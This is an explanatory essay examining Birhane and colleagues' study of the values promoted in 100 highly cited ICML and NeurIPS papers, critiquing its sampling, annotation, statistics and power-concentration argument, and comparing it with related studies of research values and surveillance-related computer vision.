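# "The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" and what machine learning papers prioritise

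## How the study was done and what it counted

Machine learning researchers develop programs that learn tasks from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. They publish mainly at conferences, and to get a paper accepted they have to persuade other researchers that the work was worth doing. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined how they make that case. Six people read 100 highly cited papers sentence by sentence and noted which qualities the authors presented as merits, whether the authors connected the project to a need outside the field, and whether they mentioned any harm it might do. In almost every paper, the authors promoted performance. In 15 they made at least some case for a societal need, and in two they mentioned a possible harm.

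The six researchers were Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri, Dallas Card, William Agnew, Ravit Dotan and Michelle Bao. Their fields included robotics, language processing, philosophy and community organizing. They presented the study at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where researchers discuss the social effects of computing. The papers they read came from two older and more technical conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). *Examining responsibility and deliberation* (2022) calls NeurIPS a "top-tier" venue.

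Institutions judge researchers by whether they publish at either conference, so researchers write their submissions to win over reviewers from the same community. Birhane and colleagues reason that a submission therefore shows what its authors believe the community wants. Citations add a second filter by showing which accepted papers other researchers went on to use.

The study uses "value" as the philosophy of science does, to mean a property that people consider desirable in a given kind of thing, such as speed in an antelope. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn named accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as values of scientific theories. Values in this sense need not be moral, and the study's list includes "memory efficiency". They still guide what researchers do. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, attribute "a distinctive normative dimension"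 to research values and trace their influence on technical decisions. Dotan had already argued with Smitha Milli, in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), that social and political values shape the discipline itself, for instance when it turns from one type of model to another. Birhane and colleagues say that a sentence "uplifts" a value when it presents the value as a merit or a goal.

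### Which papers, and what the choice allows

The team took citation counts from Semantic Scholar, a public database of scientific papers, and picked the most cited ICML and NeurIPS papers of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The last two years were the newest available when the work began. The team included the earlier two to avoid mistaking a short-term trend for a lasting one, and to compare papers a decade apart. The study's appendix lists 53 papers from 2018 and 2019, 45 from 2008 and 2009, and two from 2010 that were included because of database errors (the team mentions only one). Because of a retraction, one of the 53 never appeared at NeurIPS.

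The annotators read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, but not its methods or experiments. They annotated over 3,500 sentences, or about 35 per paper. They would have missed a caveat about misuse in a technical appendix.

The study used what social scientists call purposive sampling, which means choosing documents because they are informative rather than drawing them at random. The sample supports a close description of these 100 papers and an argument that they matter because so many people build on them. Because it isn't random, it can't be used to calculate a margin of error or to estimate what percentage of all machine learning papers share a given feature.

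Selecting papers by citations may also bias the results. Researchers cite what they can reuse, and the list includes many general-purpose tools, such as the software library PyTorch and the image-recognition model EfficientNet. A paper about a system built for one hospital can easily point to a societal need, but it will probably get fewer citations. Societal justifications could well be more common in ordinary papers than in famous ones. Birhane and colleagues accept that their sample is limited and leave it to future work to test whether their results hold for other years and conferences, but their conclusion still refers to "the discipline of ML".

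### From seven principles to 59 values

The annotation scheme began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature. The team deliberately looked for these so that it could report their absence with some confidence. In a pilot on ten randomly chosen papers, the annotators marked any of the seven they found, added a new label whenever they found praise for some other quality, and argued until everyone agreed on all ten papers.

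They used that list to go through the full set, comparing each sentence with the existing labels and adding new ones only by consensus. The list grew to 75 labels, and they then merged those that overlapped. They merged accuracy and "state-of-the-art", the field's term for beating every earlier result, into performance. They merged seven narrower labels, including low cost, data efficiency and reduced training time, into efficiency. The published total is 59 values, but the merges in the appendix remove only twelve labels, which would leave 63.

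The annotators also gave each paper as a whole two scores. The first rates the justificatory chain, their term for the reasoning by which authors link their project to a wider goal. It runs from 1, where the authors never mention a societal need, to 4, where they rigorously justify the connection to one. The second rates the discussion of negative potential, from no mention of possible harm to a discussion that deepens the reader's understanding of it. To reach the top level on either scale, a discussion needed only to be as detailed as a normal discussion of a project's technical implications, whether or not the annotators found it convincing. They also recorded the authors' employers and funders.

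They did all this by hand, having found that simple automatic classifiers missed the subtler values.

### Two papers at opposite ends

*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), has the best pair of scores. They open with a social problem: people spread false stories to earn advertising money, sway opinion and even change the outcome of elections, and language models could soon write such stories in bulk. To study the threat, they built Grover, a generator that can write a whole news article from a headline. Human raters gave articles from known propaganda websites an average of 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and 2.42 after Grover had rewritten them. The best existing detectors distinguished Grover's articles from real news with 73% accuracy, while Grover itself, retrained as a detector, reached 92%. From these results they argue that researchers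 should release such generators, because defenders are at a disadvantage without them.

Each step in that argument leads from the social problem to the technical work and back, and the annotators gave it a 4 for justification. For negative potential, they rated it "discusses", the third of four levels.

That second score looks too low. Birhane and colleagues criticize the two papers that mention harm for treating it in a mostly abstract and hypothetical way, quoting "possible unwanted social biases" as an example. The phrase is a passing remark in the last lines of the Grover paper, but Zellers and colleagues spent much of that paper measuring the harm their own model could do, including an estimate that an adversary could train it for about $25,000. Under the annotators' rule about technical detail, the paper could reasonably have been rated at the top level.

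Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018) are at the other end with *Video-to-Video Synthesis*. Their system turns a sequence of sketches, body poses or labelled outlines into realistic video, including street scenes up to 30 seconds long. They justify the work by its usefulness for building intelligent agents and for robotics and computer graphics. The annotators did not count these applications as a societal need, so they gave the paper a 1.

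It also got the lowest score for negative potential, although Wang and colleagues name face swapping as an application and demonstrate a model that changes the faces in news briefings. They trained that model on a dataset that other researchers had made for detecting forged faces. In their discussion section, they list only technical failures. The system struggles with turning cars, a car may slowly change colour, and visible flaws appear when a user swaps trees for buildings.

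### Labels on single sentences

The appendix also has 100 randomly drawn sentences with their labels, so anyone can check the annotators' work. Many are straightforward. For example, the annotators marked a sentence introducing "a simple and fast algorithm" with Simplicity, Fast and Novelty, and Fast later counted towards efficiency.

The annotators seem to have chosen other labels more for a word than for its meaning. In research ethics, beneficence is the duty to do good to people. The annotators gave the label Beneficence to a sentence about the "beneficial effect" of a training method on test scores, and to another that introduces the "benefits" of a mathematical technique. They gave Simplicity to a sentence about the lower layers of a network detecting "simple features". They gave Progress to the opening sentence of the Grover paper, a warning that progress in text generation has raised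 concerns about misuse, and Learning from humans to a later sentence on further ways an adversary might use such models.

The annotators had the whole paper in front of them, so they may have had reasons for some of these choices that don't show in an isolated sentence. The two clearest slips also run against the study's thesis that ethical values are rare, because they add to the count for one of those values.

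Another group of labels shows how broad "uplift" is. The study applied the label Generalization even where authors admit that their paper "does not address the test loss", meaning the model's error on new data. That is defensible, because people apologize for leaving out what they think they should have included. But the percentage for generalization counts papers whose authors treat it as desirable, and is little evidence of whether they achieved it or even tried.

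### The counts

Six values dominate the study's results. Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), reports an earlier version of these results, and its figures differ from the paper's by more than a reader might expect.

| Value | Thesis, 2021 | Published study, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 87% | 96% |
| Generalization | 79% | 89% |
| Building on past work | 79% | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 72% | 85% |
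| Efficiency | 73% | 84% |
| Novelty | 63% | 77% |
| Autonomy, justice, respect for persons | 0% | 0% |

A paper counts towards a value if even one of its sentences has that label, so the figures measure how widespread a value is but not how much weight papers give it. Merging several labels into one value also raises the figures. For example, a paper counts towards efficiency if it has any of eight labels.

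But merging cannot fully explain the rise between the two versions, because quantitative evidence and novelty went up by 13 and 14 points without appearing among the listed merges. The annotators report going back over the papers, and presumably they found more instances when they did. The list of values also shrank, from 67 in the 2021 preprint to 59 a year later. Both sets of numbers are in circulation, and *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) uses the older figure of 87% for performance.

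The next table shows the scores for societal need. Its last column tallies the individual scores that Birhane and colleagues print beside each paper in their appendix.

| Score | Connection to a societal need | Published share | Papers in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stated and rigorously justified | 4% | 3 |
| 3 | Stated and somewhat justified | 11% | 9 |
| 2 | Stated, not justified | 17% | 16 |
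| 1 | Not mentioned | 68% | 71 |
| 0 | No such level in the published scheme | – | 1 |

The columns do not match, and one paper, on learning separate factors of variation in data, has a score of 0 on a scale that starts at 1. Birhane's thesis used five levels, the lowest for papers that do not justify how they reach their technical goal, and reported 1, 71, 16, 9 and 3%, which exactly matches the appendix tally. The team seems to have revised the scores for publication but left the old ones in the printed list, which matters to anyone reusing the paper-level scores. Under the old scores, 12 papers make some case for a societal need, compared with 15 under the new ones, and the finding holds either way.

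For negative potential the list and the published table agree.

| Discussion of negative potential | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 98% |
| Mentioned, not discussed | 1% |
| Discussed | 1% |
| Deepens understanding | 0% |

The one discussion of such harms is in the Grover paper (Zellers et al.), and the one mention is in the paper that introduced SuperGLUE, a set of test tasks for language models (Wang et al.). In a summary of the preprint for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also titled *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Gupta (2021) points out that researchers developed much of the vocabulary for these harms only recently. That may excuse the papers from 2008 and 2009, but it is less of an excuse for the later half of the sample.

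### How far the annotators agreed

Two people annotated each of 40 papers, which allows a check on consistency. When they labelled sentences with values, the pairs agreed 87% of the time. Yet the study's kappa for values is only 0.45, which its authors call moderate. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what luck would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

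If two readers each apply a label at random to 14% of cases, both will apply it in about 2% of cases (0.14 × 0.14) and both will withhold it in about 74% (0.86 × 0.86), so they will agree about 76% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 87% of the time, that is 11 percentage points above chance out of a possible 24, and kappa is about 0.46. If they each applied the label to half the cases, chance agreement would be only 50%, and the same 87% would give a kappa of 0.74.

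With 75 labels, most of them absent from most sentences, two annotators constantly agree that a label is absent. Birhane and colleagues used a variant, fuzzy Fleiss' kappa, which allows several labels per item, and they computed it on the values in each paper. The arithmetic above therefore illustrates the effect but does not reconstruct their figure. The figure in the thesis is higher, at 0.61, but it is Cohen's kappa, a different statistic, so comparing the two does not show that agreement got worse.

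The team measured agreement on the paper-level scores with a weighted kappa, which counts disagreements between neighbouring levels less than those between distant levels. Kappa was 0.60 for societal need and 0.79 for negative potential. The second figure is less solid than it looks because 98 of the 100 papers ended up at the lowest level, so it must depend on how the pairs handled a very small number of papers. The annotators also largely agreed on which values are more common, with a Kendall's W of 0.80 on a scale from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones.

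These figures all come from annotators who built the scheme together and met regularly to discuss it. Gupta asked for a test with a broader set of annotators from a variety of fields. Birhane and colleagues concede that others might choose somewhat different values and label some sentences differently, but expect them to find the same values at the top. Performance, at 96%, seems safely ahead of justice, at zero, because no plausible amount of disagreement over single sentences would close the gap. The order within the top six seems less certain. Generalization and building on past work differ by only one paper, and efficiency ranked fourth in the thesis but fifth in the published study.

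## The authors' reading: values that concentrate power

Birhane and colleagues argue from these counts that researchers define and apply the field's leading values in ways that "centralize power", so that the work mostly benefits people and institutions that are already powerful and neglects the least advantaged. They reject the idea that machine learning is neutral. They admit that hardly anyone defends this idea in print, but they think it underlies familiar remarks, such as that long-term effects are too hard to predict, or that whoever supplied bad data is to blame for a harmful system.

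High percentages alone can't show that these values concentrate power, since a paper that praises accuracy could be useful to anyone. The argument also depends on what researchers mean by each value and how they measure it. For this, the team relied on close reading and printed randomly drawn sentences to illustrate the main values. The agreement statistics cover the labels and the paper-level scores, but they don't measure whether a second team would find the same political themes.

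### Performance and generalization

Researchers usually measure performance as the share of test cases that a model gets right, with every case counting equally. Birhane and colleagues call equal weighting a choice that may work against people who are rare in the data. Suppose a test set has 950 faces from one group and 50 from another. A model that is right on 98% of the first group and 60% of the second scores 96.1% overall, higher than a model that is right on 95% of both. Fairness researchers have proposed alternatives, but the team found no discussion of them in the 100 papers.

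The team also objects to the datasets researchers use. Authors tend to reuse large datasets from earlier papers so they can show an improvement on an earlier score. These datasets are built on the assumption that each example has one true label, and none of the sampled authors consider whether the people pictured consented. Few institutions can gather and process data on this scale. In the thesis, Birhane gives the example of a spam-filtering paper whose authors claim a "real-world application", by which they mean a mail service with hundreds of thousands of users, such as Yahoo or Google might run.

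Ranking by accuracy also rewards whoever can pay for computing. Travis LaCroix and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni give an example in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, researchers will rate a model that gains 0.5% after a month of computing above one that gains 0.45% after a week.

Equal weighting can give a minority worse service even when the model comes from a tiny laboratory. Dependence on huge datasets and long computing runs is a different problem, because it affects who can do the research at all. Only this second problem is straightforwardly about the concentration of power.

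In these papers, generalization means performing well on further samples, datasets or tasks. Birhane and colleagues say that authors seldom explain why they chose those tasks or why success on them should carry over to others. They worry more that people who prize generalization come to want one model for every setting, and then force each setting into a common representation when a particular community might have needed a different tool, or none. None of the sampled authors acknowledge that a model that extends past patterns to new cases can also carry old injustices forward, or that it may help to produce the pattern it predicted once people act on its predictions.

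A sceptic could answer that accuracy and generality are values of knowledge, and that they are useful to hospitals and charities as well as advertising companies. Accuracy and scope are both on Kuhn's list. Birhane and colleagues reply that a model is accurate only by some metric on some dataset, and that somebody had to choose both.

Philosophers have given that reply a good deal of support. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022) compare machine learning benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers rank models, with IQ tests. Intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and praises, so whoever decides which tasks belong in a test of it also decides which abilities matter. Some psychologists try to avoid this problem by defining intelligence statistically, as the hidden factor that best explains people's scores across many mental tests. Blili-Hamelin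 and Hancox-Li answer that this helps only with general ability and leaves open which narrower abilities to test. *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, a 2023 article in moral philosophy, argues that values also enter through design choices inside the program, and not only through the data and the decisions people make at the end.

Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, is more reserved. Many different rules fit any finite set of examples, and some philosophers conclude that values must settle which rule an algorithm picks. Sterkenburg finds some of these arguments "too quick", because designers also have epistemic reasons (reasons to do with getting things right) for their choices. But Sterkenburg agrees that putting those reasons into practice inevitably involves other value judgements.

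So the case against strict neutrality is strong, but it takes a further argument to show that value-laden research concentrates power. A value-laden choice of metric can, for example, favour a small clinic over a large company.

### Efficiency

Birhane and colleagues come closest to showing with numbers that a value concentrates power when they discuss efficiency. An efficient method uses less of something, such as time, memory or labelled data. They argue that researchers mostly present the saving as a way to run larger models on more data, which helps those who already have the most computers. They compare this to Jevons's paradox, the observation in economics that people often use more of a resource when they learn to use it more efficiently. Of the 84% of papers that promote efficiency, only 15%, or about 13 papers, value requiring few resources. The team found no paper with evidence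 that efficiency helps communities with few resources or lowers carbon emissions.

The 15% figure probably understates the interest in saving resources. The merged efficiency category includes labels such as low cost and memory efficiency, while "Requires few resources" remained a separate value. Researchers could therefore praise their method for running on a cheap machine with little memory without their paper being counted among the 13.

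The ten efficiency sentences that the team drew at random are also less one-sided than the argument. Two link efficiency to scale. One describes training on over 100 million film ratings, and the other a system that "scales to thousands of machines". A third links it to smaller models instead. EfficientNet reports beating the best earlier accuracy with 8.4 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The other seven call a method fast or efficient without saying what the saving is for. The full papers may make a purpose clear, but these sentences alone don't establish that efficiency usually means scaling up.

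Jevons's paradox doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns how much of a resource is used, not who uses it. Total use can rise because lower costs let new people take part. In one sampled paper, the researchers complain that an earlier method for designing networks automatically used 450 graphics processors for three to four days. A university group would gain a great deal from a method that needed less computing. PyTorch, also in the sample, is free to download, and the annotation scheme has a label for this kind of merit, "Facilitating use", with sharing code as its example.

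Birhane and colleagues do not discuss free software as a counterweight to the concentration of power. They come closest when they remark that a state-of-the-art image dataset benefits machine learning researchers and also the big companies that have the computing power to exploit it. The same reasoning applies to code. A student and a company can both use PyTorch, but only the company has a data centre to run it on, so both may gain while the gap between them widens. Testing this would require data on who uses these tools and for what, which the study did not collect.

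### Novelty and criticism

Most of the sampled authors present a new method or theorem. Very few offer a philosophical argument, or an old method applied in a new area, as the main merit of their work. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the field rewards technical novelty. They also say that authors point out the limits of earlier work mainly to promote their own, and rarely criticize other people's datasets, methods or goals. Birhane and colleagues argue that this makes the field conservative, with researchers testing on the same data for years or decades.

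Birhane's thesis gives the example of two large image collections that their makers withdrew. After the withdrawal, other researchers found copies still circulating on file-sharing sites and counted hundreds of later uses in published papers.

The sample does contain open criticism, though, some of it very successful. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, one of the most cited papers of 2018, sets out to break other researchers' defences against deliberately altered inputs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, from 2019, questions how meaningful scores on the field's best-known benchmark are. Another paper, on models that sort documents by topic, reports that several recently used methods for evaluating these models are inaccurate and can change which model appears best.

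All of this is technical criticism, but the study's sharper claim is about social criticism. Birhane and colleagues write that "novelty is denied" to work that criticizes or corrects socially harmful aspects of datasets. That may be true, but they can't show it with accepted papers that have thousands of citations. They would need to look at rejected submissions.

### What the silence means

The research team chose conference papers because tight page limits force authors to decide what to emphasize. On that view, the limits make the lack of any mention of society more informative. But authors use the space for what reviewers will check, so even one who worries a good deal about misuse could leave the subject out.

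Another defence is the division of labour. Someone who proves a theorem about how networks learn may have nothing useful to say about policing or hospitals, and may reasonably leave those subjects to people who do. This defence draws on the value-free ideal, which, according to *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024), has dominated science and engineering since the 1950s. Its supporters hold that scientists should concern themselves with values such as predictive accuracy and explanatory power, and are not obliged to consider social and ethical ones.

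That paper rejects the principle with an argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Douglas holds that social values need not make science less objective as long as they play an indirect role. Scientists may use them to decide how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of a mistake, but not as a substitute for evidence. For example, a researcher who claims that a model detects tumours has to decide how many missed tumours are acceptable, and can't do so without thinking about patients.

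Birhane replies more harshly in the thesis, arguing that researchers have "to some extent abdicated" responsibility for hard questions about deployment, and that well-funded company laboratories are then free to build on the work without facing those questions either. But Birhane grants that it is "not surprising" for researchers to prefer tidy problems, since real-world complications make it harder to draw clean conclusions.

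The division of labour is a fair defence for much of the sample, which includes many purely theoretical papers, but a poor one for work on face swapping or identifying people in images, where the harmful use is close to the demonstrated use. Birhane and colleagues also observe that none of the authors explain why they can't speak to possible harm, and the defence would be more convincing if some of them said whose job that was.

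### Companies, universities and cause

The study's other evidence about power is a count of the institutions behind the papers. A narrower measure counts papers with at least one author from a company, and a broader one also includes papers with company funding.

| Measure | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| Author from any company | 24% | 55% |
| Author from big tech | 13% | 47% |
| Author or funding from any company | 45% | 79% |
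| Author or funding from big tech | 21% | 66% |

The paper counts 15 firms as "big tech", ranging from Google and Microsoft to Element AI, a Canadian start-up. Over the same decade, the share of papers with university ties fell to 81%, almost the same as the share with company ties. Among papers with university authors, 80% had ties to one of the world's top 50 universities for computer science.

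Birhane and colleagues cite an automated survey by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, who found company authors on 30% of all ICML papers and 35% of all NeurIPS papers in 2019. Company authors are therefore more common on the most cited papers than on the conferences' papers as a whole. All these counts stop in 2019, before general-purpose chatbots reached the public.

In the published study, Birhane and colleagues say only that the influence of powerful players is "consistent with" values that centralize power, and they leave causal claims about the companies to others. They cite Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, who compare how technology companies sway academic debate to the strategies of the tobacco industry. Birhane goes further in the thesis, writing that the industry's values play "a key role in actively shaping" the research. As an example, Birhane cites a report that Google had asked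 its researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light.

The study's numbers are evidence against the simple explanation that companies brought these values into the field. Only four of the 100 papers did not uplift performance. Even if all four were among the 47 older papers, 91% of the older papers would still have uplifted it, at a time when 24% had a company author. By the same reasoning, at least 66% of the older papers uplifted efficiency. Both papers that mention harm date from 2019, so none of the older papers mentioned it, and companies did not introduce that silence.

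In an appendix, the team used simple classifiers trained on the annotations and estimated that performance claims had gradually become more common at NeurIPS since 1987. According to Ahmed and Wahed, corporate participation in conferences was fairly static until 2012. The evidence is rough, and the team itself advises caution, but the timing also suggests that researchers cared about performance before corporate participation grew.

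Companies could still have changed what it takes to perform well. Deep learning, the training of large layered networks, needs a great deal of computing, and Ahmed and Wahed link the rise in corporate papers after 2012 to ImageNet, the dataset on which deep learning had its first major success. If they are right, a technical change drew companies into the field, where they benefited because researchers already valued high scores. This explanation fits the data better than the idea that companies taught academics to want accuracy. Most of the political argument still holds, because a value can benefit powerful companies even if they didn't introduce it.

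### How others have taken it up

This reading has drawn little direct criticism. Machine learning researchers seem to have published few replies, for or against, and most documented reactions come from people already sympathetic to it. In the summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gupta calls the study "a significant contribution" and repeats the argument about power without challenging it. Gupta also asks for a wider test of the annotations and a way to run the analysis continuously so that the field can correct itself. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite the study as evidence that technical priorities depend on social values.

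LaCroix and Luccioni rely on the study more heavily and less carefully. They report that 79% of the papers had authors with ties to corporations, but that figure applies only to the papers from 2018 and 2019, and it includes funding. Across all 100 papers, the share is closer to 63%. They also name interpretability among the most common values, although it is not one of the study's top six.

LaCroix and Luccioni use the study to argue for new rules on disclosure. Researchers at companies would have to reveal what their employer's internal review had changed in a paper. Conferences might give authors a list of values to choose from, so that reviewers could see, for example, whether they had given up accessibility for performance. Over time, a serious mismatch with the community's values could count towards rejection. LaCroix and Luccioni expect some readers to call this censorship, and answer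 that reviewers already judge papers by their own values without saying so.

That is a reasonable answer, but a list of value names would miss much of what Birhane and colleagues criticize. If an author ticked "efficiency", the reviewer still wouldn't know whether the savings were meant for bigger models or cheaper ones.

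## What other methods and other fields show

The study's counts are based on six readers' judgements of 100 famous papers. Reading thousands of ordinary papers in the same way would take years, so most researchers who wanted to cover a wider range have used programs to analyse the text.

### The team's own trial

Birhane and colleagues tried this themselves, in an appendix. For every value with at least 20 labelled sentences, they trained a classifier that saw only which words a sentence contained, not their order. They kept back 300 sentences to test the classifiers on and scored each one with F1, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged sentences that really have the label, with recall (R), the share of sentences with the label that the classifier finds:

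F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is a much better guide than accuracy when a label is rare. If 20 of the 300 test sentences praise simplicity, a classifier that never flags anything labels 280 sentences correctly, or 93%, but its F1 is 0. One that flags 20 sentences and gets 10 of them right has precision and recall of 0.5, and so an F1 of 0.5.

Most of the classifiers scored about 0.5 or less, and the one for "Unifying ideas", a fairly common label, scored 0. The classifiers for performance, accuracy and state-of-the-art all scored above 0.75, probably because authors express these values in a small set of words such as "accurate" and "errors".

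The team then ran the classifiers on all ICML and NeurIPS papers from 2008 to 2020. The values ranked in broadly the same order as in the hand count, and many appeared even more often. This is weak support for the hand count, because the classifiers covered whole papers and a single flagged sentence was enough to count a paper as expressing a value. A classifier that wrongly flags just 1% of sentences will flag about 92% of 250-sentence papers in which the value never appears.

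The estimated rise of performance language at NeurIPS since 1987 comes from the best of these classifiers, so it deserves more trust than estimates from the others. It is still tentative, because the team trained the classifiers almost entirely on papers from four recent years and the estimate would also rise if papers got longer.

The trial also couldn't test the study's most striking results. No sentences were labelled with justice, autonomy or respect for persons, so the team couldn't train classifiers to detect these values. The team didn't try to automate the scores for societal need and possible harm.

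### Ten values across computer science

Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) got better results in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, with programs that were no more sophisticated. They studied ten values: performance, novelty, efficiency, generalizability, simplicity, usability, openness, understanding, integrity (fairness, bias, privacy and ethics) and societal implications. Two of them labelled 1,032 sentences, each from a different abstract, covering 86 conferences and journals. They then built lists of words that signal each value and reached F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.88. The word lists beat large language models on at least five of the ten values, but the models tested date from 2024 at the latest, and current ones might well beat the lists.

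Jiang and colleagues don't explain why they did so much better than the earlier trial, but two differences probably account for much of it. Their categories are broader, so a program can confuse robustness with flexibility and still be right, because both count as generalizability. They also used only abstracts, where authors rely on stock phrases such as "propose a technique", which signals novelty. The two sets of scores come from different test sentences, so they can be compared only roughly.

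The word lists were then applied to 226,600 abstracts from 32 subfields, published between 2013 and 2022. Researchers in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video, stress performance, generalizability and novelty, which were all among the top six values in the hand-read papers. Researchers in computer architecture and operating systems also stress performance, along with efficiency, so an emphasis on measurable results seems to be common in computing rather than specific to machine learning. But researchers in computational biology, the ethics of computing and the study of how people use computers mention openness more often than those in traditional fields, and simplicity, efficiency and novelty less often.

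Over the decade, seven of the ten values became more common in abstracts from the AI subfields (robotics, computer vision, language processing and machine learning). Jiang and colleagues don't say which seven. They interpret the rise as AI researchers stating their values more clearly, which is more plausible than a change of priorities when most values rise together. Later figures in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) look less even. By 2024, its measures of novelty and scale at machine learning venues had reached roughly 2.2 and 3.0 times their 2015 levels, while its measure of rigor had risen less.

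None of this can check the finding that 98 of 100 papers never mention possible harm. Abstracts are short and promote the paper, and authors tend to leave their caveats for the end of the paper. Jiang and colleagues warn against using their data to draw conclusions about full papers. Their categories wouldn't help much either, because the societal category is about benefits such as well-being, and the integrity category covers new methods for protecting privacy as well as warnings about bias.

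*How Good Is NLP?* (2021) bears more directly on societal need. One researcher read all 570 long papers from the 2020 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics and judged that 89 of them, or 16%, had a clear social benefit. Birhane and colleagues found at least some case for a societal need in a similar share of papers, 15%, but the two figures measure different things. The researcher judged each paper by its topic and counted work on interpretability and robustness, whether or not the paper argued that society needed it. Still, the count covered ordinary papers as well as famous ones, and it gives no sign that social aims are common when papers aren't selected by citations.

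### How authors frame their introductions

Authors make most of their case for a project in the introduction. In *Research Borderlands*, Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025) surveyed 78 researchers, then interviewed ten of them, all of whom write for several fields. Nine said that moving a paper to another field meant highlighting different aspects of it. One said that fields disagree about which part is the value of the paper and which is "the icing on the cake".

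These interviews support Birhane and colleagues' reasoning that a submission shows what its authors think the community wants. But if a researcher can present the same results as an advance in accuracy for one audience and as a help to teachers for another, the text is poor evidence of what that researcher cares about.

Bhatt and colleagues then analysed 81,178 introductions from 11 communities within computer science. They used Jiang and colleagues' labelled sentences to build their own word lists for the ten values. The lists had an average precision of about 73%, so roughly a quarter of the resulting labels were wrong. The team calculated the share of each community's sentences that expressed each value, then compared these profiles by cosine similarity. This score is 1 when two communities mention the values in the same proportions, even if one mentions all of them twice as often.

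Machine learning scored 0.88 against the other communities combined, and language processing scored 0.97. So machine learning has the more unusual mix of values, while language processing is close to the average for computer science. The scores don't show whether performance, novelty or other values account for the difference.

Bhatt and colleagues used a language model to look for numerical evidence in paper introductions, and found it in a smaller share of sentences in machine learning than in the other communities, 0.47% against 0.63%. This is surprising, because five of the ten interviewees described communities that strongly favour numbers, and machine learning was one of their examples. Bhatt and colleagues take the small variation in this share among papers in machine learning, language processing and AI as a sign of a strong norm. That argument isn't very persuasive, because a share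 so close to zero has little room to vary.

This doesn't refute Birhane and colleagues' finding of quantitative evidence in 85% of papers. They also read discussions and conclusions, counted a paper if even one sentence qualified, and accepted any mention of experiments, with or without a number.

### From papers to patents

All these studies examine what researchers write about their own work. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) examines what other people do with that work, by tracing papers from CVPR, the main computer vision conference, to the patents that cite them. It covers more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 and more than 23,000 patents. Kalluri, Agnew and Birhane worked on both this study and *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*.

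The team read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents by hand and noted the most specific kind of human data each technology extracts.

| What the technology targets | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Human body parts, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Human bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes and offices | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal data, such as preferences or location | 1% | 5% |
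| Unspecified | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to the study's main result, that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extract data about humans. The team sampled only papers that at least one patent cites, so the 90% does not describe computer vision research as a whole.

Patents can reveal a use that a paper's text leaves out. Kalluri and colleagues found papers whose text mentions only "objects", although their figures or datasets show that some of the objects are people. One paper claims to improve object classification, and the tiny labels in its first figure include "person sitting". Someone who counted only stated values would find nothing about surveillance in such a paper, but a patent that cites it and describes a system for monitoring people is evidence of that use. This evidence is limited because many patented inventions are never built,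 and a patent may cite a paper only as background.

The team searched the full set of patents for words that indicate surveillance. The share of patent-cited papers with at least one citing patent that contained such a word rose from half in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. The number of these papers rose more than fivefold. Most of that increase comes from the growth of patenting in general, since the number of papers cited by any patent grew 3.5 times, from 664 to 2,327.

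The word list is also very broad. It includes "hand", "man", "office" and "purchase" as well as "surveillance" and "prison", and a patent counts if any listed word appears anywhere in it. The team checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable ones such as "store", but a long patent could still easily match just because it contains the phrase "on the other hand".

A deeper problem is that the team starts from a very broad definition of surveillance, which covers any gathering of, or attention to, data that can be connected to other people. A program that picks out the furniture in a photograph of an office therefore belongs to the same pipeline as one that recognizes faces at a border. Without the category of human spaces, the totals fall to 72% of papers and 70% of patents. These are still large majorities, but they include work on pedestrian detection, which cars need in order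 to brake automatically for people.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower definition in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*. It counted work on tasks such as facial recognition and crowd counting, and estimated that this work made up about 5 to 8% of computer vision papers between 2015 and 2019. Most of the difference between this estimate and 90% comes from the definitions and samples used. CSET also found that the most common tasks in the field are general-purpose, which fits Kalluri and colleagues' point that research with no stated focus on people can end up in a surveillance patent.

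Luca Soldaini, one of Kalluri's co-authors, defended the broad definition in an interview for 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*. Soldaini argued that a self-driving car films pedestrians without their consent, and that police have requested such footage as evidence. This is a good reason to worry about the cars, but it applies to anything with a camera, even if its software can't recognize a person. The definition works well for showing how much computer vision *could* serve surveillance, but it can't separate research that makes surveillance easier from research that merely involves pictures of people.

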